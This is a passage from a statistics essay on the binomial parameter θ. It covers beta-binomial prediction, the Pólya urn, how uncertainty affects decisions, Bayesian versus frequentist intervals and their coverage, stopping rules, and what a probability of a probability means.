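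*The Ap Distribution*, an online essay on an idea of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, compares two coins that both have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on the first toss. One is known to be fair. The other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. The first toss leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 for the fair coin but moves it to 0 or 1 for the other, and later tosses don't change either probability.

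### Several cases at once

For several future patients, the doctors need more than the mean. Let Beta(α, β) now be their current distribution, with any data already in it, so that α = 5 and β = 35 for the clinic. If θ were known, a particular sequence of m patients with y positives would have probability θ^y (1 − θ)^(m − y). Averaging this over the beta density adds y to one exponent and m − y to the other, just as real data would, so the integral is again a beta function. Multiplying by the number of possible orders gives

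P(y positives among m) = C(m, y) B(α + y, β + m − y) / B(α, β)

This is the beta-binomial distribution. Updating a mixture of beta distributions uses the same average to set the new weights, but here it applies to patients the clinic has not yet seen.

The difference from a binomial distribution is easiest to see in an unbroken run of successes. Someone with a uniform prior and someone certain that θ is 1/2 both give the first trial a 1/2 probability of success, but the probabilities they give to longer runs quickly diverge.

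| Successes in a row | θ uniform | θ certainly 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/1024 |

The rule of succession explains the middle column. The first success has probability 1/2, the second has probability 2/3 given the first, the third has probability 3/4 given the first two, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. The probability of ten successes in a row is the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11, which cancels to 1/11. Under the uniform prior, every number of successes from 0 to 10 has this same probability, and Gnedin notes that Bayes used this evenness to argue that the prior was uninformative. If θ were known to be 1/2, five successes would have a probability of about 0.25, and ten would be very rare.

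The probability that two trials both succeed is the average of θ², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so for a given mean, a wider spread in θ makes two successes more likely. Pearl imagines a coin from a disreputable gambler that has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads with probability 0.6 and a 10% chance of landing heads with probability 0.4. The variance is only 0.002, so the probability of two heads is 0.252 instead of 0.25. Pearl also describes a defective machine that makes 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. The first toss is still even, but the probability of two heads is 0.495, almost double the figure for a fair coin. If the first two tosses are a head and a tail, the coin must be fair.

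The clinic's uncertainty is between these extremes. For the next 20 patients, both the Beta(5, 35) posterior and a rate fixed at 0.125 predict 2.5 positives on average, but they give different probabilities to unusual counts:

| Positives among the next 20 | Beta(5, 35) | θ fixed at 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.069 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| 8 or more | 0.011 | 0.002 |

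If the clinic stocks treatment for seven patients, the probability that it will run short is about 1 in 93. Doctors who assumed the rate was exactly 0.125 would calculate about 1 in 540. They would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly six, even though their probability for the next patient would be correct.

### How the results depend on one another

The spread is wider because the patients' results are independent only given θ. While θ is unknown, each positive result makes the next one more probable.

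Fortini and Petrone stress that this dependence is part of the doctors' probability assessment and is not physical. One patient's infection need not cause another's. If the doctors did not know θ but treated the results as independent, their probability for the next patient would stay the same whatever the earlier results were, so they could not learn from them.

To measure the dependence, write 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and let μ = α / (α + β) be the current mean. Each future result has variance μ(1 − μ). The covariance of two results is the probability that both are positive minus μ², which is the variance of θ, or μ(1 − μ) / (α + β + 1). Dividing this by the variance of one result gives a correlation of

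1 / (α + β + 1)

The correlation between two results equals the difference that one result makes to the prediction for the next. The clinic's next estimate will be 6/41 after a positive result and 5/41 after a negative one, a difference of 1/41, or about 0.024. Under a uniform prior, the two estimates are 2/3 and 1/3, so the correlation is 1/3.

The variance of the total number of positives is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of patients:

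variance = m μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (m − 1) / (α + β + 1)]

The part before the brackets is the binomial variance at a rate of μ, and the part inside them is the factor that inflates it. For one patient the factor is 1, so the spread doesn't affect the prediction for a single case. For the next 20 patients it is 1 + 19/41, or 1.46, so the variance is 3.20 instead of the binomial 2.19.

We can split the variance of 3.20 into two parts. About 2.13 would remain on average if the doctors learned θ, because 20 patients would still be a small sample. The other 1.07 comes from not knowing θ, and this part's share of the variance grows with m. For the next 2,000 patients, the doctors expect 250 positives with a standard deviation of 104, compared with 15 if θ were fixed at 0.125. As a share of the patients, these standard deviations are 5.2 and 0.7 percentage points. Chance variation between patients nearly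 averages out in a group that large, but uncertainty about the rate remains because it affects all the patients together.

Statisticians also use the beta-binomial distribution for groups whose underlying rates really differ, where the extra variance has another cause.

### The Pólya urn

An urn with no unknown rate produces the same dependence. It starts with α red balls and β black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with one more of the same colour, so each red ball drawn makes red more likely next time. Gnedin traces the scheme to a study by Andrey Markov, and it became widely known through later work by Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya.

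After n draws, x of them red, the urn holds α + β + n balls, of which α + x are red. The probability that the next ball is red is therefore (α + x) / (α + β + n), which is the clinic's formula. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour follows Laplace's rule of succession, and one that starts with 5 red and 35 black balls reproduces the clinic's predictions for its next patients.

The order of the colours doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Starting with one ball of each colour, red–black–red and black–red–red both have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. In general, the numerators for red are α, α + 1, α + 2 and so on, those for black are β, β + 1, β + 2 and so on, and the denominator grows by one at each draw, so rearranging the colours only rearranges the numerators. Trials with this property are exchangeable, and Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable series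 of successes and failures has the same probabilities as independent trials with a single unknown θ.

If the drawing continues indefinitely, the share of red balls approaches a limit, but the limit differs between runs. Across many runs that start with 5 red and 35 black balls, the limits have a Beta(5, 35) distribution. Someone who saw only the colours drawn could not tell whether the balls came from this growing urn or from an ordinary urn sampled with replacement, whose unknown share of red had that distribution.

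The physical processes are different, though. In the growing urn, drawing a red ball changes the urn's contents and so the chance of red on the next draw, whereas a positive test at the clinic changes only what the doctors know. Fitting the beta-binomial formula to a set of counts therefore can't show whether early successes cause later ones.

### When the spread changes a decision

The predicted probability for a single case depends only on the mean, but the spread can still matter to a doctor's decision about the next case if the result can guide later choices.

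Suppose a machine takes a stake of 1 and pays back 2 with unknown probability θ, and otherwise pays nothing. A player with a uniform prior for θ is equally likely to win or lose 1 on the first play, so that play has an expected gain of 0. A win raises the probability of success to 2/3, so a second play after a win has an expected gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A player who plays again only after a win reaches the second play half the time, so the whole game has an expected gain of 1/6.

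If θ is known to be 1/2, the player learns nothing from a win, and the second play is worth no more than the first. The game is also worth nothing to a player who must commit to both plays in advance, even with a uniform prior, because its value comes from being able to stop after a loss.

The first play has an expected gain of 2E[θ] − 1, where E means the average over the player's distribution. The second, which happens only after a win, adds 2E[θ²] − E[θ], so the whole game is worth 2E[θ²] + E[θ] − 1. When the mean is 1/2, this total is exactly twice the variance of θ:

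| What the player believes about θ | Chance of a second win after a first | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Uniform | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.50 |

More plays make learning more valuable. If the prior is uniform and the player can stop at any point within three plays, the best strategy has an expected total gain of 1/3. Over a very long series, the average gain approaches 1/4 per available play, because a careful player keeps using a machine with θ above 1/2 and soon abandons most of the others.

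Pearl takes a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A specialist knows from a referral clinic's records that a new patient has a 10% chance of gastric cancer, but wants to ask more questions before choosing a procedure. The probability may still be 10% after the questions, but an endoscopy may now be reasonable because further questions would change little. Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer anything. The refusal doesn't make the 10% any more secure, but it removes the reason to wait, because an unsettled probability justifies a delay only if the doctor can learn something in the meantime.

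### Is a single probability enough?

Cases like these led to a long argument on the online forum LessWrong. In *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability*, Chapman (2013) described gambling boxes that take a dollar coin and return either two dollars or nothing. A brown box pays out 45% of the time. Two green boxes look identical, but one pays out 90% of the time and the other never does. A player with 100 coins draws a box at random from a sack.

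On the first coin, a brown box and a green box both have a 45% chance of paying. If the box is brown, the player should keep the coins, because each coin bet returns 90 cents on average. If the box is green, the player should try a coin or two, then bet everything if it pays. The best rule is to give up after two failures, which leaves the player with about $138.60 on average if only the original 100 coins can be bet. Chapman concluded that a single probability does not capture everything the player knows, and proposed using a distribution over probabilities, or "meta-probability".

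Jeremy Salwen replied that single probabilities were fine and that the mistake was to ignore the later effects of the first coin. To show this, Salwen reduced the problem to a green box and two coins, and listed all four strategies with ordinary probabilities for their outcomes. Keeping both coins leaves $2.00, and inserting both returns $1.80 on average. Inserting the second coin only after a win gives an average of $2.26, and inserting it only after a loss gives an average of $1.44. Choosing the strategy with the highest expected value, as usual, gives the right answer without a distribution over probabilities.

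Laplace's uniform prior and certainty that a coin is fair give the same probability for each toss taken alone, but different probabilities for sequences of tosses. Another commenter therefore argued that the spread of θ is a feature of an ordinary probability distribution over sequences and requires no addition to probability theory.

Chapman answered that decision theory could solve the puzzle, and that the post had already done so. Chapman was claiming that two situations with the same probability call for different decisions. Chapman also argued that any calculation over strategies already contains reasoning about probabilities of probabilities. A commenter who agreed added that a player who remembers only 0.45 can't work out what to do after the first coin. The player also has to remember the colour of the box, or a distribution that carries the same information.

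Chapman's third kind of box, the blue box, shows how much the figure leaves out. A random number of its 100 holes are open, from 0 to 90, and each open hole adds one percentage point to the chance of a payout.

| Box | First coin pays | Second pays after a win | Second pays after a loss | Average money from two coins, stopping after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | $1.86 |
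| Blue | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.32 | $1.99 |
| Green | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.08 | $2.26 |

With two coins, only the green box is worth trying. With three, the blue box is too.

Salwen also offered a parody. An employee earns $100 a day, but a disorganised employer pays the accumulated wages on one unpredictable day each week. Every morning the employee works out that the chance of being paid that day is one in five, values the day's work at $20 and stays at home. Replacing the one in five with a narrow distribution around 0.2 would not help, because the mistake is ignoring the wages that build up. The reply was that the chance could also be one in five if 20% of employers paid every day and the rest never paid. In that case, one unpaid day would be a good reason to quit, so the employee needs to know more than the figure of 0.2.

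Both sides accepted the same calculations and disagreed mostly about what "a single probability" meant. Chapman is right that the probability of the next payout is not enough to choose a strategy, but ordinary probability does not fail here, as Salwen says, because it can assign a probability to every possible sequence of payouts. Chapman accepted that the opening had misled readers and rewrote it.

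Using a distribution for θ takes far less bookkeeping than listing every possible sequence of wins and losses. A hundred plays have 2^100 possible sequences, which is too many to list. If the plays are exchangeable, the player needs only the prior and the numbers of wins and losses. With a beta prior, the player needs to track only the current α and β.

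## Random variable or fixed binomial parameter

Every calculation so far has given θ a probability distribution. Most introductory statistics courses instead treat θ as an unknown constant and only the data as random. Statisticians call this approach frequentist, or classical, because its probabilities are frequencies over many repetitions. For the clinic, the repetitions are other samples of 20 patients that the doctors might have drawn from the same population. The number of positives would follow a binomial distribution across these samples, while θ stayed the same.

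A frequentist has no prior for θ and so no posterior. Any frequentist statement about uncertainty describes how well an estimation method works across imaginary samples.

### Estimating a constant

The usual frequentist estimate of θ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. For the clinic, the log-likelihood is 3 log θ + 17 log(1 − θ) plus a constant. Its slope is 3/θ − 17/(1 − θ), which is zero at θ = 3/20. In general, the estimate is the observed proportion, x/n, which is also the posterior mode under a flat prior.

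Over repeated samples, x/n averages θ, so it is an unbiased estimator. Its standard deviation is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Substituting 0.15 for the unknown θ gives a standard error of 0.080 for the clinic's estimate.

A frequentist can assess the Bayesian estimate in the same way. With the Beta(2, 18) prior, the posterior mean after 20 patients is (x + 2)/40. This estimate is biased towards 0.10 but varies half as much between samples as x/n. If the true rate is 0.10, its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.034, compared with 0.067 for x/n. If the true rate is 0.50, its error is 0.208, compared with 0.112 for x/n. The posterior mean is more accurate for true rates between about 0.03 and 0.27 and less accurate outside that range. Doctors with good reason to expect a rate in that range could therefore prefer it without treating θ as random.

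Bayesians who call θ a random variable can still agree that it has one true value. Cameron (2010), in *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy*, defines a Bayesian interval as one that the experimenter assigns some probability of containing the true value.

Sometimes θ varies, as when a factory's batches have different defect rates. Frequentists then accept a distribution for θ because it describes frequencies, but they object to a prior that describes only what someone knows.

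### Five intervals from the same counts

The simplest frequentist interval is the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate:

x/n ± 1.96 √( (x/n)(1 − x/n) / n )

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For 3 positives in 20, the limits are −0.006 and 0.306. An infection rate cannot be negative, so the lower limit suggests that the normal approximation is poor here.

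The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, also uses the normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error separately for each possible θ. It contains every θ for which the observed proportion is within 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. If θ were 0.30, for example, the standard error would be 0.102, and 0.15 would be only 1.46 standard errors away, so 0.30 is in the interval. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

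(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] √( (x/n)(1 − x/n) + z²/(4n) )

The clinic's limits are 0.052 and 0.360. The centre of the interval is 0.206, the proportion the clinic would have observed with nearly two more positives and two more negatives.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit, 0.032, is the θ at which the probability of 3 or more positives is 2.5%, and its upper limit, 0.379, is the θ at which the probability of 3 or fewer is 2.5%.

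The remaining two intervals are Bayesian, and each spans the central 95% of a posterior. The Jeffreys interval uses a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, a common choice when the analyst has little prior information. The other uses the doctors' Beta(2, 18) prior.

| Interval | Limits for 3 in 20 | What the 95% refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.006 to 0.306 | The share of samples in which the method should capture θ, if the normal approximation were good |
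| Wilson | 0.052 to 0.360 | The approximate share of samples in which the method captures θ |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.032 to 0.379 | The minimum share of samples in which the method captures θ, whatever θ is |
| Jeffreys | 0.044 to 0.349 | The probability that θ is in this interval, given a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior |
| Credible interval from Beta(5, 35) | 0.043 to 0.242 | The probability that θ is in this interval, given the doctors' prior |

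The clinic's Clopper–Pearson interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of samples, but the clinic can't say that the rate has a 95% probability of being between 0.032 and 0.379. For doctors whose posterior is Beta(5, 35), that probability is 99%. They can say that θ has a 95% probability of being in their credible interval, 0.043 to 0.242, but only if they accept the prior and the binomial model. The credible interval is much shorter than the others because the prior counts as 20 more observations.

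### Clopper–Pearson limits as beta quantiles

Although the Clopper–Pearson method has no prior, its limits are percentage points of beta distributions. Bayes's table shows why. If someone throws 20 balls onto the table, at least 3 of them land within a distance p of one side exactly when the third-closest ball does. The number of balls within p has a binomial distribution with chance p, and the distance of the third-closest ball has a Beta(3, 18) distribution. Therefore

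P(3 or more positives in 20 | θ = p) = P(a Beta(3, 18) variable is at most p)

The lower limit, where this probability is 2.5%, is the 2.5% point of Beta(3, 18). By the same argument, the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(4, 17). For x successes in n trials, Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives Beta(x, n − x + 1) for the lower limit and Beta(x + 1, n − x) for the upper.

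With 3 positives and 17 negatives, a Beta(0, 1) prior updates to Beta(3, 18), and a Beta(1, 0) prior updates to Beta(4, 17). Both priors are improper because the area under each curve is infinite, but both posteriors are proper. The Clopper–Pearson interval takes its lower limit from the first posterior, whose prior favours low rates, and its upper limit from the second, whose prior favours high rates, so it is wide.

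The Jeffreys posterior, Beta(3.5, 17.5), is halfway between the two. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) point out in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Jeffreys interval is always inside the Clopper–Pearson interval. The Jeffreys interval also nearly matches the one produced by a frequentist adjustment called mid-P, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. A frequentist could therefore use the Jeffreys interval without accepting its prior.

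### How often the intervals capture the true rate

Twenty patients can produce only 21 different counts of positives, so we can calculate coverage exactly by adding up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate θ. If θ is 0.05, the Wald interval contains it when there are 1, 2, 3 or 4 positives. Those counts have a total probability of 0.64, so the coverage is far below the intended 0.95.

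| True θ | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys | Beta(2, 18) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

Brown and his co-authors calculated the Wald interval's coverage directly from binomial probabilities and found that it stays erratic even in larger samples, where many textbooks say the interval is safe. With 100 trials, the coverage of the 95% interval is 0.952 if θ is 0.106 but 0.911 if θ is 0.107. The interval for 6 positives in 100 has an upper limit of about 0.1065, so it includes 0.106 but not 0.107, and the coverage drops by the whole probability of getting 6 positives.

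More data can make the coverage worse. At θ = 0.5, coverage is 0.951 for 17 trials and 0.919 for 40. At θ = 0.005, it rises to 0.945 at 591 trials and falls to 0.792 at 592, because the interval from a single positive no longer includes 0.005.

Brown and colleagues also looked at the conditions that 11 popular textbooks set for using the Wald interval. One common condition is that nθ and n(1 − θ) should both be at least 5. Nobody can check this without knowing θ, and meeting it doesn't guarantee good coverage. With 40 trials and θ = 0.5, both figures are 20, but coverage is 0.919. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they suggest the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. Their follow-up, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*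 (2002), supports these recommendations and finds that the Agresti–Coull interval is the longest of the five it compares.

The statisticians who commented on the 2001 paper agreed that the Wald interval should be replaced but disagreed about what should replace it. George Casella objected to intervals whose coverage sometimes falls below the stated level: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta said they would rather hire a fortune teller who exceeds the claimed accuracy than one who falls short of it. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are approximate, so 95% should mean "close to 95%", and that guaranteeing coverage reduces precision. In one comparison with 25 trials, intervals with guaranteed coverage were up to about 8% to 10% longer.

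If coverage only has to be close to 95% on average, someone has to choose how to weight the values of θ in that average. Thulin makes this choice explicit by using a beta distribution as the weights and adjusting the Clopper–Pearson interval until its average coverage is 95%. With 20 trials and equal weight on all values of θ, a nominal level of only about 90% gives that coverage. The weights serve as a prior would, even though the result is a frequentist interval.

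Credible intervals have this kind of average coverage automatically. Suppose the rates of a large number of populations follow Beta(2, 18), and 20 people are tested in each. Among the populations with exactly 3 positives, the rates follow Beta(5, 35), so 95% of them lie between 0.043 and 0.242. The same holds for every other count, so 95% of all the intervals contain their population's rate. The coverage of 0.40 at θ = 0.40 hardly affects this average, because rates above 0.30 have a probability of only 1% under the doctors' prior. But if the clinic's population has one of those rare rates, the doctors will usually get an interval that doesn't contain it.

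This result should temper some of the praise for Bayesian intervals. Cameron recommends intervals based on a uniform prior partly because their coverage, averaged evenly over almost the whole range of θ, is very close to the stated level for every sample size from 1 to 100. But using a uniform prior guarantees this match when the average is taken over the whole range. The intervals' performance at particular values of θ is more useful evidence, and there the Jeffreys and uniform priors do well except near 0 and 1.

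Researchers who score language models face the same problem, because some tests have only a few dozen questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 data sets for each at 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval and the credible interval from a uniform prior did well. The credible interval's average coverage was guaranteed to be right because the accuracies came from its own prior, but it also generally did no worse than the Wald interval when the simulated models were mostly strong or mostly weak. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose ranking models by their posterior means after repeated attempts at each question. With a uniform prior, this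 gives the same ranking as average accuracy. On one set of competition problems, both rankings of 11 models took about 27 attempts per question to settle, compared with about 48 for the best version of Pass@k, a score based on the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The posterior adds a measure of uncertainty, which shows when two models are too close to rank.

### When the stopping plan matters

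Suppose published guidance puts the infection rate at 0.30 and the doctors suspect that their population's rate is lower. A frequentist can test θ = 0.30 with a p-value, the probability, if θ = 0.30, of a result at least as far in the suspected direction as the one observed. To calculate it, the doctors must specify which other results were possible.

If the doctors planned to test exactly 20 patients, the p-value for a rate of 0.30 is the probability of 3 or fewer positives, which is 0.107. If they planned to continue until the third positive, which was the twentieth patient, the p-value is the probability of needing 20 or more patients. This is the same as the probability of at most 2 positives in the first 19 patients, which is 0.046. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the doctors would reject a rate of 0.30 under the second plan but not the first, even though the records for all 20 patients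 are identical. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval also changes, from 0.379 under the first plan to 0.331 under the second.

The posterior is the same under both stopping plans if the prior is the same. If the sample is fixed at 20 patients and three test positive, the likelihood is 1,140 θ^3 (1 − θ)^17. If testing stops at the third positive, and that is the 20th patient, the last result has to be positive. That leaves 171 possible orders, so the likelihood is 171 θ^3 (1 − θ)^17. The constant cancels in Bayes's rule, so a Beta(2, 18) prior gives a Beta(5, 35) posterior under either plan. The posterior probability that θ is at least 0.30 is 0.003, or 0.086 with a flat prior. Some formal rules for choosing a prior, including the one behind the Jeffreys prior, give different priors for the two plans, and the posteriors then differ too.

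Both p-values also equal posterior probabilities, by the same identity that gives the Clopper–Pearson limits. The first, 0.107, is the probability that θ exceeds 0.30 under Beta(4, 17), which comes from a Beta(1, 0) prior. The second, 0.046, is the same probability under Beta(3, 17), which comes from a Beta(0, 0) prior. Changing the plan has the same numerical effect as removing one success from the prior.

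Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, uses "stopping rule principle" for the view that the plan for when to stop collecting data is irrelevant to the evidence once the data are in. Fletcher quotes a well-known 1963 statement of it by Edwards and colleagues, "You may stop when tired, when interrupted by your telephone". The case for this view is that the doctors' plan had no effect on who was infected. If two doctors tested the same 20 patients together, one intending to stop at 20 patients and the other at the third positive, it seems odd for them to draw different conclusions. If they lost their notes about the plan, they couldn't calculate a p-value.

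The principle applies only if the decision to stop carries no information about θ beyond the results so far. It still applies when sampling stops because of those results, but not when sampling stops because another hospital has called to report an outbreak, since the call is also evidence about the rate.

Frequentists reply that the plan affects how easily the doctors could have been misled. Mayo's *Blogging the likelihood principle* (2012) sets out the frequentist view that a report is missing relevant information if it omits whether the number of trials or the number of successes was fixed. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo objects to calling stopping rules mere "intentions", because they change a test's error probabilities.

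The clinic example shows the size of this change. Suppose the true rate is exactly 0.30, and a doctor with a flat prior hopes to announce that it is lower, which requires a posterior probability of at least 95% that the rate is below 0.30. If the doctor checks only once, after 20 patients, this takes 2 or fewer positives, which has a probability of 3.5%. If the doctor checks after every patient and stops as soon as the posterior probability reaches 95%, the probability of a false announcement within 20 patients rises to 11%. Eight negatives in a row at the start would be enough. With unlimited patients, the doctor is certain to make a false announcement eventually, yet the posterior is then the same as if the doctor had fixed the sample size in advance.

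A Bayesian can answer that the 95% is still correct on average. Among many populations whose rates follow the flat prior, at least 95% of such announcements would be true, no matter how the doctor decided when to stop. Fletcher also describes a limit on how far sampling can mislead someone with an ordinary prior. For example, if a hypothesis starts with a probability of 5%, the probability that its posterior ever reaches 50% is at most 10%.

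Fletcher argues that this limit doesn't remove the problem, because an experiment can be unreliable even if it isn't certain to mislead. In one of Fletcher's examples, the share of white-eyed flies in a population is either 0.5 or 0.6. An experimenter catches flies until the data favour 0.6 or the sample reaches seven. If the true share is 0.5, the experimenter ends with data favouring 0.6 about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a fixed sample of seven.

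This is the same disagreement as the one over coverage. The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the prior, while the frequentist wants a guarantee at each value of θ, including 0.30. A reader who shares the doctor's prior can ignore the stopping plan, but one who doesn't, or who suspects that the doctor chose the prior to suit the conclusion, has good reason to ask about it. Both sides agree that the plan matters when designing a study. Backe (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, defends the plan's value for judging in advance how well an experiment will distinguish between hypotheses.

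### Can a constant have a distribution?

The most basic objection to the Bayesian approach is that θ is a constant, and a constant has no distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains that if probabilities are physical frequencies or tendencies, they belong to repeatable events. A positive test is repeatable, but the hypothesis that θ is below 0.20 is "categorically true or false, once and for all".

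Bayesians reply that the probability of such a hypothesis is epistemic, meaning it measures belief or information. People routinely assign such probabilities to settled facts. For example, once a lab has finished a patient's test, the result is fixed, but a doctor who hasn't opened the report can still sensibly assign a 12.5% chance to a positive result.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

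 The objection shows that a posterior probability is not a frequency, but it doesn't show that frequencies are the only legitimate probabilities.

The frequentist's probabilities also don't measure how likely a hypothesis is given the data. The encyclopedia uses R. A. Fisher's example of a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She is right about all five cups, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, if she is guessing. This is the share of guessers who would pass the test. Calculating the share of those who pass who are guessers also requires a prior probability. The encyclopedia assumes a one-third prior probability that she has a real ability and would be right three-quarters of the time. Her five correct answers raise that probability to 0.79.

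The answer, however, depends on the prior. The doctors' prior gives a probability of 0.003 that θ is at least 0.30, and a flat prior gives 0.086. The 20 test results cannot show which prior is better.

### What changes in large samples

With enough data, the two approaches give nearly the same interval. If the clinic found 300 positives among 2,000 patients, the Wald interval would be 0.134 to 0.166, and the credible interval from the Beta(2, 18) prior would be 0.134 to 0.165. The prior would have only 1% of the weight in the posterior mean. The intervals agree for any smooth prior density that is positive around the true rate, although they still have different meanings. This agreement does not extend to a doctor who keeps testing until the result looks right, because unlimited sampling makes a false announcement more likely.

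Large samples can also widen the gap when the question is whether θ equals one exact value. Suppose 560 of 2,000 patients are positive, or 28%. A two-sided test of θ = 0.30 gives a p-value of about 0.05, which many researchers would treat as evidence against 0.30. Suppose a Bayesian assigns a prior probability of one half to θ being exactly 0.30 and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. The probability of exactly 560 positives is about 0.0029 if θ is 0.30, but only 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, when averaged over the even spread, because most of those rates predict a very different count. The posterior probability that θ is exactly 0.30 therefore rises to about 0.85.

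Statisticians call this conflict Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley. It depends on giving a single value its own prior probability. With a flat prior, the probability that θ is above 0.30 given the same data is about 0.03, close to the p-value for a one-sided test against lower rates.

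## What a probability of a probability means

The doctors' Beta(2, 18) prior gives probabilities for θ, and θ gives the probability that a patient is positive. That looks like a probability of a probability, and several philosophers and statisticians have objected to the idea. The strength of their objections depends on what θ stands for.

### Three readings of a random θ

In some problems, a random physical process determined θ, such as picking a coin at random from a drawer or throwing the first ball onto Bayes's table. The prior then describes a process that could happen again, so even a strict frequentist can accept it.

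In the clinic example, θ is the infected share of a population. It was not drawn at random, and the doctors could measure it by testing everyone. The prior expresses how strongly they believe each possible value of θ. On this reading, the phrase "a probability of a probability" is misleading, because the doctors are uncertain about a share of people rather than about a probability.

A coin has no population to count, so θ has to be its physical tendency to land heads, or the share of heads in a very long run of tosses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* takes an example from Patrick Maher, in which a coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. Someone who says the probability of heads is 1/2 means inductive probability, which is relative to the evidence, while someone who says it is either 0 or 1 means physical probability, which depends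 on the coin. A distribution for θ assigns inductive probabilities to physical ones, so it isn't circular. Here it gives an inductive probability of 1/2 to each of the two possible physical probabilities, 0 and 1.

Finally, θ may be only a device for making predictions. A doctor might deny that patients have "chances" of infection, since each either is infected or isn't, and still use Beta(2, 18) because it gives sensible probabilities for the number of positives. This doctor needs a reason to think the device does no harm, and Bruno de Finetti's theorem provides one.

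### Unknown probabilities and endless levels

John Maynard Keynes objected to unknown probabilities in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). For Keynes, a probability is a relation between a conclusion and a body of evidence. People may fail to work out what their evidence supports, but more evidence gives them a new probability rather than helping them discover the old one. In his view, it would therefore be a confusion to say that the doctors gradually learn about an unknown probability by testing patients.

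De Finetti reached a similar objection from a different theory. He held that a probability is a person's own degree of belief. On this view, a doctor who gives the next patient a 10% chance of being positive has stated a degree of belief, and there is no hidden probability for the doctor to be unsure about.

Neither objection applies to the clinic's prior if θ is a share of people. They are stronger when there is no population or stable mechanism behind θ, as with Kasparov's "chance" of beating Deep Blue, because the players and their preparation changed from game to game.

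Leonard Savage raised another worry in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If people can have probabilities about their probabilities, they seem to have no reason to stop at two levels. The doctors are unsure about θ, so they choose Beta(2, 18). They are presumably also unsure about the 2 and the 18, so they need a distribution for those, and that distribution has parameters too.

Averaging removes most of this regress, as Savage saw. The hedged prior puts 90% of the weight on Beta(2, 18) and 10% on a flat distribution. Averaging the two gives a single density for θ with a mean of 0.14, and every prediction about this population follows from that density. If the doctors added ten more levels, they could average those into a single density too.

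Averaging over prior counts can't supply precision that the doctors lack. If they don't know whether their prior count should be 15 or 25, they are unlikely to know the exact distribution of prior counts. Vague beliefs are a better reason to try several priors and see how much the answer changes than to add another level.

### Exchangeable trials

De Finetti wanted to keep the predictions and do without the unknown probability. His starting point was a judgement about order. Trials are exchangeable for someone if that person's probability for a sequence of results doesn't depend on the order in which the results come. In symbols, writing 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

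P(X₁ = e₁, X₂ = e₂, …, Xₙ = eₙ)

has the same value for every rearrangement of e₁, e₂, …, eₙ.

For example, before any tests, doctors with the Beta(2, 18) prior give a probability of 0.222 to exactly one positive among the first three patients. That positive could be the first, the second or the third. Under exchangeability these three sequences are equally probable, so each has a probability of 0.074.

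Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. The doctors can raise their probability of a second positive after seeing a first, as long as the two patients' positions in the queue make no difference. Exchangeability also depends on what the doctors know. If they learn that the last ten patients all came from one school, the order matters and they should no longer treat the 20 results as exchangeable.

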